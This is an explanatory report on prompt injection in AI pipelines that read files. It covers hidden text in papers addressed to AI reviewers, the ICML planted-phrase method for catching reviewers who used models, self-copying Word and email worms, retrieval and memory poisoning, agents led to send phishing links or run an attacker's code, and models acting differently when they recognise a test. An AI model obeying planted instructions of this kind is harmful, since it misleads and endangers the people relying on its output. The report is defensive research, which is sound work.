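Conference organisers and journal editors rely on peer reviewers' reports to decide which papers to publish. Some reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot and submit what it writes, often against the rules. Some conferences use models openly. The AI conference AAAI, for example, began giving every paper an unscored AI review alongside the human ones.

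*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 papers on the preprint site arXiv with hidden text addressed to AI reviewers. Most of these texts demanded a positive review or a recommendation to accept. Three outlined the review in detail, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin searched public sites for known phrases, so the count misses new wordings and any text that authors removed before posting. Nobody has shown that the hidden text improved the review of any of these papers.

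Some authors defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin rejects this defence because a trap could have asked for something neutral, but every instruction he found favoured the author.

Tests of such instructions produced very different results. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, gave ten models 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A hidden request for high scores raised GPT-5-mini's share of favourable ratings from 54% to 100%, and a hidden request for low scores reduced it to zero. The share among human reviewers was 43%. But *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found an average rise of only about 0.35 points across 1,441 papers, and *Publish to Perish* (2025) found no clear benefit from a real hidden prompt on GPT-4o.

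Part of the explanation is that many models rate almost every paper favourably. GPT-4o already gave the papers in *Publish to Perish* very high ratings, and several of Keuper's models rated more than 90% of papers favourably with no hidden text. A planted instruction could do little to raise those scores.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by counting only papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10. It tested 12 models on 898 papers from three past conferences. The table gives the range across the conferences for three of the models.

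| Model | Score rose | Score reached at least 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% to 74% | 63% to 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% to 13% | 0% to 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% to 13% | 0.3% to 5% |

Some of the small score increases for Claude and GPT-5.4 may be ordinary variation between two reviews of the same paper. The choice of model clearly matters, but so do the documents. With the same instruction, GPT-4o-mini raised 96% of the low scores at one conference and 26% at another. Employers or insurers would need to test a model on their own files.

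### Conferences that plant text themselves

The best evidence that hidden text can affect real reviews comes from ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Its organisers let reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed limited help from them. They then hid in every submitted paper an instruction for language models to include two particular phrases in the review. They chose each pair at random from 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

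*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. The organisers rejected 497 papers connected to 398 of those reviewers. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. The method builds on the one in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), which produced no false accusations in tests on real ICLR reviews with its strict error controls.

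In each of the 795 cases, a planted instruction passed from a file through a chatbot into a report that a person submitted under their own name, apparently without noticing. An author's instruction could work the same way. But a model may be more likely to add a harmless phrase than to change its verdict, so these cases don't show how often an author would succeed.

They also do not show how many reviewers broke the rule. The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless reviewers. In their tests, most leading models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time.

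In *IntraGuard*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to make this defence harder to remove. Their best version made chatbots include chosen phrases in 84% of tests and refuse or give a warning in 76%. But the phrases appeared in every test with ChatGPT running GPT-5.1 and in only 42% with GPT-5.2, which often treated the hidden text as an attack. In a small test on another chatbot, asking it to reword its finished review also removed most of the phrases, which survived in 2 of 12 reviews, compared with 9 of 12 without rewording. This defence depends on models obeying hidden text, so it will weaken as model makers fix that flaw.

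### Messages to the AI that inspects email and malware

Companies also use models to summarise email and label suspicious files. Employees may rely on the summaries to decide which messages to open, and security teams may rely on the labels to decide which files to investigate.

Mascellino reports that the phishing email Barracuda analysed in October 2026 looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, which many email scanners can't open. If an employee ignored the email, hidden text could make their AI assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The assistant needs no access to the payment system in that attack, because the employee makes the change.

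The text in the UAC-0099 malware was meant to make the model refuse to answer instead. The effect of a refusal depends on how the surrounding software handles it. If the software treats a missing answer as "no threat found", the file gets through. If it sends the file to an analyst, the attacker does little more than take up a few minutes of the analyst's time.

These texts come from real attacks, but there is no evidence that they fooled an assistant or scanner, so there is no effect size to compare with those for CVs and papers. Barracuda also did not say how widespread its campaign was. One reason to expect security screening to be a more attractive target is that a scanner can label any number of malicious files as safe, while job candidates who cheat compete for the same few places.

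### Fixed criteria and quoted evidence

Requiring the model to score each file against fixed criteria makes answers easier to compare, but it did not protect every model in the peer-review experiments. Keuper gave the models a standard form with separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, and GPT-5-mini still rated every paper favourably. Most of the models that resisted also failed to use the rating scale correctly, so they may have resisted only because they failed to follow instructions of any kind.

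Criteria help more if they require the model to report facts instead of opinions. The model could extract dates of employment, for example, and ordinary software could add up the years. A sentence of praise would then have no opinion to influence, but an invented job would still count.

The operator can also require a quotation for every score and have software check that the quoted words are in the file. None of the experiments above tested this. The check should expose a high score that has no support, but a quotation from a hidden list of skills would pass unless the software searched only the visible text. Quotations also can't reveal what a summary leaves out. An insurer's agent could quote three true sentences from a claim and omit the one saying that the damage is older than the policy.

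Another simple measure is to warn the model about cheating. Mu and colleagues told models to reject any candidate who tried to trick the system. In their main comparison, this cut attack success by 10.1 percentage points but raised wrongful rejections by 12.5 points. Training a model to recognise foreign instructions worked somewhat better, cutting attack success by 15.4 points and raising wrongful rejections by 10.4.

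### A second reading from the page

Comparing the extracted text with the visible page suits the tricks found in real CVs better. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that do this. One uses simple rules about size, colour and visibility to flag suspicious passages, then asks a model to judge only those. The other gives a vision model the whole CV as both images and text.

| | Rules first | Vision model |
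|---|---|---|
| Average time per CV | 1.35 seconds | 24.8 seconds |
| Average cost per CV | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Flags that were correct | 86% | 93% |

If the insurer's claims resembled CVs, checking 100,000 a month would cost about $10 with the rules or $1,340 with the vision model. Two general detectors that looked for planted instructions in the extracted text caught only 5% and 7% of the altered CVs, because most of these CVs contained none.

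Automatically rejecting every candidate whose CV is flagged for hidden text would punish some honest people. Some false alarms came from watermarks and decorative elements in CV templates, and the vision model sometimes reported that visible text was hidden.

The comparison also cannot catch persuasive writing that anyone can see. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, used an AI reviewer's feedback to rewrite the framing and discussion of papers, while leaving the experiments, figures and results unchanged. In at most eight rounds, this raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. The papers contained no hidden text or planted instructions for a detector or a careful reader to remove, so the fault is in how the model judges the work.

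### Which files people should read

People should check flagged files before penalising anyone, as the ICML organisers did. They also need to read some unflagged files, because checking only the flagged ones won't show what the detector missed. Baxi and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny near the cut-off. But in their tests with DeepSeek, a successful instruction often moved a candidate well past it, so the recruiter should check the top of the list too.

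A random sample can reveal a kind of manipulation that nobody thought to look for, but it will miss most individual cases. Zhang and colleagues read 100 CVs that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text. The true rate among passed CVs could still be up to about 3%, and at that rate the detectors would have missed more CVs with hidden text than they caught. If one in 1,400 of the insurer's claims contained a planted instruction, the rate implied for CVs, about 70 such claims would arrive each month. Staff who read 1,000 random claims a month would have roughly an even chance of seeing none of them.

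Those readers should open the original file and judge it themselves before they see the model's judgement. If they see only a fluent summary and a plausible score, they are in the same position as the ICML reviewers who submitted the planted phrases.

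## Can one file contaminate later files and later work?

A claims handler who opens the original file can correct one decision, but the pipeline may already have kept part of that file and used it elsewhere. A payload can remain in the system after its file has been processed in any of three ways. The model can copy it into a document it writes, the pipeline can store it in a retrieval corpus, or an agent can save it in long-term memory, which consists of notes it carries from one session to the next.

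### Word documents that infect other documents

Microsoft's Copilot can draft a Word document from older documents. The user attaches them or, in one mode, Copilot finds them in the user's online storage. In July 2026, the data scientist Håkon Måløy showed on his blog, En Klype Salt, that hidden instructions in a source document can spread to the new one.

TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a source document contained instructions in small white text. Copilot passed them to the model with the rest of the text, and halved every financial figure in the quarterly report it was drafting. It also copied the instructions into the report, again in white, and did not tell the user about either change.

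The finished report now contains the attacker's instructions. If a colleague uses it as a source for another document, the instructions can take effect again without the original file. The colleague has little reason to suspect the report because it came from inside the company.

Måløy gave Microsoft 90 days to respond before he published, then extended the period twice, to 144 days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
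|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms it |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases a first mitigation, a new way of editing with Copilot |
| 9 April | The mitigation blocks Måløy's original wording, but a new version of the attack works |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 as a second mitigation |
| 15 July | Måløy repeats the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6 |
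| 28 July | Måløy publishes, with the attack still working |

Microsoft responded that it had "addressed the findings". This fits Måløy's results if Microsoft blocked the versions he had reported while others still worked, as happened in April. As of early December 2026, Microsoft does not seem to have announced a complete fix. Måløy withheld the working text but described the type of attack, reasoning that companies couldn't reduce their exposure to a problem they didn't know about.

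Willison (2026) called this the first hidden text he had seen that was designed to copy itself. It is a demonstration, and doesn't show that such documents are circulating. Suppose people use each document containing the instructions as a source for *k* later documents on average, and the model copies the instructions into a fraction *p* of them. Each affected document then leads to *kp* new ones on average, so the number of new ones grows with each round of reuse if *kp* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. A report that feeds into a single annual review would not spread the instructions far, but a template that hundreds of people draft from could.

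### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a self-copying attack on email assistants, described in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They called it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. The attack uses a text that causes a model processing it to copy the text into its output, along with the result of some harmful task. If another model takes that output as input, the process repeats.

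Their test assistant automatically stored incoming email in a retrieval corpus and drew on it when drafting messages. An attacker's email could therefore sit in the corpus until the assistant retrieved it for a later draft. The model then added private details from other emails to the draft, along with a copy of the attacker's instructions. When the user sent the message, the recipient's assistant stored it and could pass the instructions on in turn.

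The attack compromised about one new assistant for every five emails the model generated. If that rate held outside the laboratory, an infected assistant would need to email more than five new recipients for the worm to grow, which is not many for an office worker. But Cohen and colleagues tested the worm only on an application they had built themselves, to avoid releasing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the test data was 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. It treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as a worm observed on public email systems. It also notes that "zero-click", the usual label for the attack, means only that the recipient needn't open an attachment or follow a link. The assistant still has to store the email, fetch it and process it.

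Cohen and colleagues also built a detector that looks for suspicious similarity between a model's input and its output. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. At that rate, the insurer would get 1,500 false alarms from 100,000 claims. The real number could be higher, because a good summary of a claim should resemble the claim.

### Getting into the top five

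A poisoned passage in a retrieval corpus has no effect until the search software fetches it. Most such software uses an embedding model, which converts each stored passage into a list of numbers and does the same with the question. It then scores each passage by cosine similarity,

sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

where *u* and *v* are the two lists. The score is highest when they point in the same direction. The software passes the few best matches, often five, to the language model. A planted passage must therefore outscore all but four of the genuine ones.

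Many earlier experiments skipped the retrieval step by placing the malicious text directly in the prompt. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested retrieval on 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 ordinary questions and planted one document per question. Instructions without added text to match the question never reached the top five results in any collection. Morris II's method for getting its emails retrieved also almost never worked under these conditions.

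Chang and colleagues mostly removed the barrier by tuning the planted text to the expected question. The software then fetched the text almost every time in most collections, and typically more than 80% of the time in the hardest ones. Tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question.

The quality of the competing passages affected these results, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 where the attack worked and up to 0.82 where it failed. An insurer with thousands of similar windscreen claims may therefore have some protection that it lacks for rare kinds of claim.

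The attacker also has to predict the question and make a good guess at the embedding model. Text tuned on one small open model reached the top five on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, while text tuned on OpenAI's model averaged 74% on other models. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine this kind of search with keyword search, or that use a second model to re-rank the results. Either might make the attack harder. They did test three simpler defences (rewording the question, filtering out unnatural text and masking random words), but none stopped an attacker who adapted to it.

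The insurer should not rely on the result for untuned text, because that test used an instruction on its own, whereas an instruction planted in a claim is surrounded by the claim's text. If the software stores the instruction and the claim as one passage, it may fetch both whenever a similar claim comes in.

### What agents did with a poisoned email

Chang and colleagues then planted emails in one Enron employee's mailbox and asked agents ten ordinary questions about its contents. Their strongest method got the planted email into the top five every time in these tests, and the table shows how often the harmful outcomes occurred with that method.

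| Outcome | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sends an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| One agent sends an email with a copy of the instructions | 18% | 64% |
| One agent runs the attacker's code | 2% | 22% |
| A team of agents runs the attacker's code | 80% | 36% |

The test used old models and only ten questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But the gap between the first two rows suggests that a payload can do harm much more often than it spreads. GPT-4o included the phishing link in most cases but usually left out the instructions the worm needed to keep spreading.

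The last two rows are more worrying for an operator who splits work between agents. GPT-4o almost never ran the attacker's code when it worked alone, but in 80% of the team trials it ran the code and sent out secret login keys. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code received only a request from a trusted agent, not the email behind it. An insurer could create the same problem by having one agent summarise claims and another draft payments from the summaries. A claimant could then influence the second agent through a summary that appears to come from a trusted source.

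### False memories

Long-term memory allows the delayed attacks described earlier, in which an agent stores a payload in one session and acts on it in a later one. The storing can also be delayed, as in a hypothetical example from Microsoft (2026). An assistant reads a document with hidden instructions and does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers those instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's content to memory. By then the user is unlikely to connect the problem to the document.

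The security company Forcepoint published a threat model for such attacks in August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes the threat model's main example, in which hidden text on a web page names a false emergency travel provider. An AI assistant saves the claim as a fact about how the organisation books travel. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that provider.

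The month in that example is an illustration. Published studies mostly measure whether a false memory works at all. MINJA, an attack presented in 2025, got its records into memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal more than 70% of the time on three models. Neither figure measures how long a false memory lasts in normal use. MINJA's attacker typed ordinary questions to the agent, which is easier than planting text in a file and hoping the agent saves it. TechRadar also cites a later paper that describes the test conditions as idealised.

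In one attack, however, researchers used planted content to write false memories into a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev. A single compromise could then leak data from later conversations. Microsoft patched the flaws in early 2026.

Companies are already trying to influence assistants' memories for marketing. In 60 days of links found in email traffic, Microsoft (2026) identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. Most of the prompts asked an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies had put them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, so nothing happened unless a person clicked. Microsoft found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but it didn't count how many memories they changed. It also lists documents and emails as a possible route for such prompts, and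 a pipeline that reads files automatically would need no click.

### When files share a prompt or a store

An operator might process claims in batches of twenty because sending the standing instructions once per batch is cheaper than sending them with every claim. But a planted instruction in one claim can then affect the other nineteen. At the rate implied by the CV study, about 70 claims a month would contain a planted instruction. Processing one claim per prompt would directly expose only those 70, while processing twenty per prompt would expose about 1,400, most of them from honest customers.

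If the agent processes the claims one after another in the same conversation, the text of the first claim remains in the prompt for all the later ones. Even separate conversations can affect each other through something they share.

| What the claims share | How one claim can affect another |
|---|---|
| Context | The model reads both claims in the same prompt or conversation |
| Memory | The agent saves a note from one claim and uses it for the next |
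| Cache | The pipeline reuses an altered file or summary to save time |
| Storage | One job writes a document that another job later reads |

Cline's bug-report agent and its release job ran separately, but a shared cache linked them. Saved files can link agents in the same way. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the idea behind Morris II to a worm that moves between different agent systems through files that remain after a session ends. Starting a new session therefore does not give an agent a fresh start if the operator lets it reopen its old working files.

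The insurer's corpus creates a similar loop, because the summary of one claim can enter the prompt for the next similar claim. If that summary contains the planted instruction, the later summary may contain it too. Deleting the first claim would then leave both summaries, and the instruction in them, in the corpus.

### A fresh start for each file

The simplest protection is to give each file its own model call, with no text left over from other files. If the model runs as an agent, the operator also has to clear the agent's working files and block it from writing to any memory or cache that other jobs use. This costs more because the model has to reprocess the operator's standing instructions for every file.

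It also prevents the model from comparing claims, which is useful for finding fraud. Ordinary software can do some of this comparison by matching account numbers, photographs or repeated passages, without putting the full text of several claims in one prompt. The insurer could also decide that a new claim doesn't need summaries of old ones. If the agent can draft a correct payment from the claim and the policy alone, removing the corpus from its prompt completely prevents contamination by that route.

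### Labels that follow the text

Where the pipeline must reuse text, it should record where that text came from. A summary of a stranger's claim is still untrusted, even though the insurer's own agent wrote it. If the pipeline labels the summary as an internal document, it loses track of the source, much as the team of agents did when one of them passed on a request from a planted email.

A basic rule is that every new item inherits the sources of everything the model read to produce it. If *S*(*d*) is the set of original files behind item *d*, and the model read items *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>n</sub>, then

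*S*(*d*) = *S*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*d*<sub>n</sub>).

Software outside the model has to apply the rule, because a planted instruction could make the model leave out a source. Microsoft likewise recommends recording a memory's origin before saving it and controlling access with ordinary software instead of instructions to the model. Some system designs also use such labels to block actions, as a later section explains.

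According to TechRadar, Forcepoint proposes storing each memory entry with its source, the source type, whether a user confirmed it, and a risk score. An entry would score higher if it is meant to shape future behaviour or introduces an unfamiliar contact. Payment details would get extra weight whatever their source. If a new entry contradicted an old one, the system would hold it until a user confirmed it. This would help the insurer most with changes to account numbers, but a false memory that sounds routine and contradicts nothing could still get a low score.

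Labels also become less informative as text passes through more steps. If every summary draws on five earlier ones, a new summary can have up to 155 ancestors within three steps (5 + 25 + 125). Eventually nearly everything would carry an untrusted label, and staff could no longer use the label alone to decide which items to inspect first. Drawing on fewer old summaries keeps the labels useful.

### Finding and deleting what a file left behind

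Suppose the insurer discovers a planted instruction in a claim it processed in March. With a complete record of sources, it can search for every item whose set *S* includes that claim, which should find the extracted text, summaries, corpus entries, memories, cached copies and draft payments. Without that record, staff could search for text that resembles the instruction, but they would miss a summary that the instruction had distorted without appearing in it.

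Måløy suggested that documents written with AI should carry metadata listing their source material and the model's edits. This would let a company trace an infection afterwards, though it would not stop one. Microsoft says it wants to be able to trace what Copilot read, what it saved to memory as a result, and how that memory influenced later conversations. Copilot already records memory updates in the customer's audit logs, and administrators can search for and remove AI-related data with Microsoft's existing compliance tools.

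The insurer should keep the original file and a copy of the affected items for investigators, in a place no agent can read. It can then delete the affected items from the working system and rebuild legitimate summaries from clean sources. The labeling rule will flag some summaries that the payload never changed, but rebuilding all the flagged ones is safer than guessing which to keep.

Deletion can't reverse a payment or recall a letter, but staff can use the record to list the decisions to review, including decisions on claims from customers whose own files contained nothing wrong.

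## How well do current models and filters resist planted instructions?

An insurer would have much less to trace and delete if its agent ignored planted instructions. Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source, the operator can mark the untrusted text in the prompt, and a separate program called a detector can search each file for planted instructions before the model reads it. These defenses make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out, whereas some of the system designs in the next section offer guarantees.

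In some tests, models now follow very few planted instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model followed about one in 480. In another company's test of the same model, an attacker with 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of success. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting, the number of attempts, and whether the attacker could adjust to the defence.

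### Training a model to rank instructions

Rules such as OpenAI's Chain of Command only work if the model follows them, so developers use examples to train models to do so. In a typical exercise, the model receives a task from a user and a document containing an instruction planted by someone else. It earns a reward for finishing the task without obeying the planted instruction. If the reward depended only on ignoring that instruction, the model could learn to abandon the task whenever a file looked suspicious.

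OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to write attacks because people write them slowly. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and revises its approach until it reaches a goal such as uploading private data to an outside server (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train other models to resist such attacks.

When OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the public competition described earlier, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A model tested only against human attackers may therefore look safer than it is.

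The table shows how often indirect attacks succeeded in OpenAI's own tests, which use GPT-Red. The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last two figures come from 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's October system card.

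| Model | Date of figures | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | August 2026 | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | 4.20% |

In OpenAI's test, Astra followed planted instructions about one-eighteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But assuming OpenAI kept the test the same, the new Sol improved much less, and the new Luna did worse than the old one. This matters because an operator with 100,000 files a month has a strong reason to choose a cheaper model. If 70 of those files contain a planted instruction, the rate implied by the CV study, and these instructions succeed as often as the attacks in OpenAI's test, Astra would follow about one every seven months and GPT-6 Luna about three a month.

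Most real planted instructions are cruder than GPT-Red's, so they would probably succeed less often. TechRepublic also warns that these percentages come from attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in a working product.

Astra also improved on a different kind of test. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board filled with instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra opened or used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

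### Marking the untrusted text

An operator usually can't retrain a commercial model but can change how the prompt presents a file, which is the idea behind spotlighting. The software that builds the prompt might put special markers around the file's text, or insert a symbol between its words, and tell the model to treat everything marked this way as data. The markers give the model a cue throughout the text about where the words came from.

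Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested a version that marks the trusted text instead. They also tested prompt sandwiching, in which the software repeats the operator's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. The insurer's software, for example, would ask for a summary both before and after the text of the claim.

Both methods require few resources, and their early results looked very good. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

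### AgentDojo and single attempts

Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo in 2024 to test agents that use tools on untrusted data. It has 97 ordinary tasks set in simulated office, chat, banking and travel applications. In one type of test, the user asks for something routine, and the benchmark places an attacker's instruction in an email or file the agent will read for the task. Software then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

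It also checks whether the agent finished the user's task, with and without an attack, because an agent could get a perfect security score by refusing to open any email.

AgentDojo lets researchers add new attacks, but many evaluations use only the fixed attack texts supplied with it. This can make a defence look better than it is. The texts may predate the defence, in which case they weren't designed to get around it. They are also public, so a model may resist them because it has seen similar ones in training. A score based on one attempt per task also understates the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed at least once, as an earlier section showed.

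### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the defence they meet. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

The researchers automated their attacks with software that repeatedly generated texts, scored how close each came to the attacker's goal, selected the most promising and used the results to generate better ones. In one version, a language model revised the best texts so far. In another, the model writing the attacks also learned from the scores by reinforcement learning. A third used the target model's internal calculations, but was less reliable. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

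These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, the success rate rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. Human contestants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. The same types of attack worked with or without a prompt-based defence, so the added instructions had mostly protected against the specific attack texts in the benchmark.

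The 12 defenses also included detectors such as PromptGuard (the Meta classifier from the PDF study) and models trained to resist attacks. None of them was robust. Catching nearly everything in a standard test set is little evidence that a detector will stop an attacker who can test against it first.

The 90% figure is not an estimate of how often a fraudulent claimant would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and feedback after each attempt, which a claimant would rarely have. They also tested the defences on different benchmarks, some of which had nothing to do with files or tools.

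But the researchers had good reason to test this way, because they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken. They argue that a few days of computing time is not a real barrier. An attacker could spend those days practising on a copy of the insurer's model. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so this criticism came partly from the companies that build the models.

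### Rates for models released in 2026

Developers now report results against stronger attackers, though they still measure different things. The table gives the main figures with their settings.

| Model and setting | Attacker | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's agent tests | GPT-Red, an automated attacker that revises its attempts | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
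| GPT-6 Astra, coding, tool use and computer use, with safeguards | 1,810 selected attacks from 2026 contests | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | Same attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | Average per attempt | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | Average per attempt | 2.09% |
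| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | Repeated attacks | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, public competition | People who could revise their attacks | Average per attempt | 0.5% |

The second and third rows come from a test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition. It tested OpenAI's models against attacks from its contests earlier in the year. The attacks were therefore adaptive when people wrote them, but nobody revised them to beat Astra. An attacker who did might succeed more often.

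OpenAI's internal test also appears to be easier in some way than Gray Swan's, given the 8.5% result. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, 15 attempts would give the attacker at most about a 3% chance. To reach 8.5%, Gray Swan's attacks must have succeeded at least 0.6% of the time on average, even with safeguards on. One possible reason is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to test Astra, while Gray Swan's attacks came from outside. The two tests also used different tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

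In the public competition, the average attack success rate across all 13 models was about 3%. This is hard to compare with results from tests that count any harmful action, because most attempts in the competition also had to hide the attack to succeed.

The two coding rates come from a summary of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 by the company Digital Applied (2026). The fall from 2.09% to 0.41% is large, but Anthropic's overall assessment in the card is that Fable 5's resistance to attacks on agents is broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and another earlier model. Its sister model, Mythos 5, though, achieved the best result at the time on Gray Swan's benchmark.

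The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen with safeguards on, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 57.1% of cases. The insurer's agent reads forms and calls a policy search, which neither test covered, so these results don't show how often planted instructions would succeed against it.

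Comparing suppliers is even harder because they disclose different things. In June 2026, VentureBeat summarized four suppliers' disclosures. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 included an outside benchmark, an automated attacker and 129 browser environments. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported an internal test of "connectors", which link a model to other services. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models nearly always pass it. Google published a model card and a separate safety report for Gemini 3, and Meta offered open models with a set of security tools.

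Google DeepMind (2025) described using an automated system that constantly attacked the Gemini models of that time in realistic ways to find weaknesses. This resembles OpenAI's approach, but an operator can't tell from a description of the method how often attacks succeed. To compare Gemini 4 with the models in the table, an operator would need its attack success rate, along with the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

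### Why an update calls for a new test

Both leading suppliers have updated their models since these tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 system card eight days later. The older rates may not apply to the new versions, and an update can make a model weaker in some respects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the new models less resistant to jailbreaks and made adjustments that partly solved the problem. Jailbreaking is a different attack from a planted instruction, but the insurer should still rerun its own tests before switching to the new versions.

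Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. According to 鲍, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 models sometimes mistook an artificial obstacle in other safety tests for a prompt injection. If a model is more suspicious of a test file than of an ordinary repair estimate, its test score will overstate its resistance. Putting test instructions in copies of real claims and running them through the whole pipeline can reduce this problem.

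### When more training attacks gave less protection

An experiment from November 2026 found that the variety of attacks used to train a model can matter more for its safety than the number. The success of automated attackers such as GPT-Red therefore does not necessarily mean that every attack added to training makes a model safer.

In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes how researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two published attack tools by running both against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks not used in the training.

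| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which an attack worked | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks used for training | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst attack success rate after training | 47.5% | 27.5% |

PISmith found far more attacks, but the model trained on them was easier to hijack. The researchers think this is partly because the tools kept reusing tricks that worked. For example, a tool might fool the agent by claiming the user's task was already finished, then reword that claim thousands of times. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks were based on wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

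The final test had only 40 tasks, with 19 hijacked in one case and 11 in the other, so the gap could be partly due to chance. The researchers also chose tasks on which simple attacks had beaten the untrained model, which makes both rates higher than they would be on ordinary work. But the larger collection gave worse protection in three of the four comparisons they ran. Their explanation also fits the uneven results in Anthropic's repeated tests, where attacks succeeded many times in some scenarios and never in others.

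The same team built a training system called PIPETTE to address the problem. It groups successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request.

On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers who could revise their text over about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% compared with 61.86%, a difference of three tasks out of 97), so its added safety did not come from refusing tasks.

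A vendor's claim that it trained or tested a model on a million attacks is therefore hard to interpret. The insurer should ask how many techniques those attacks covered, and how the model performed against techniques it wasn't trained on.

### A detector and 100,000 claims

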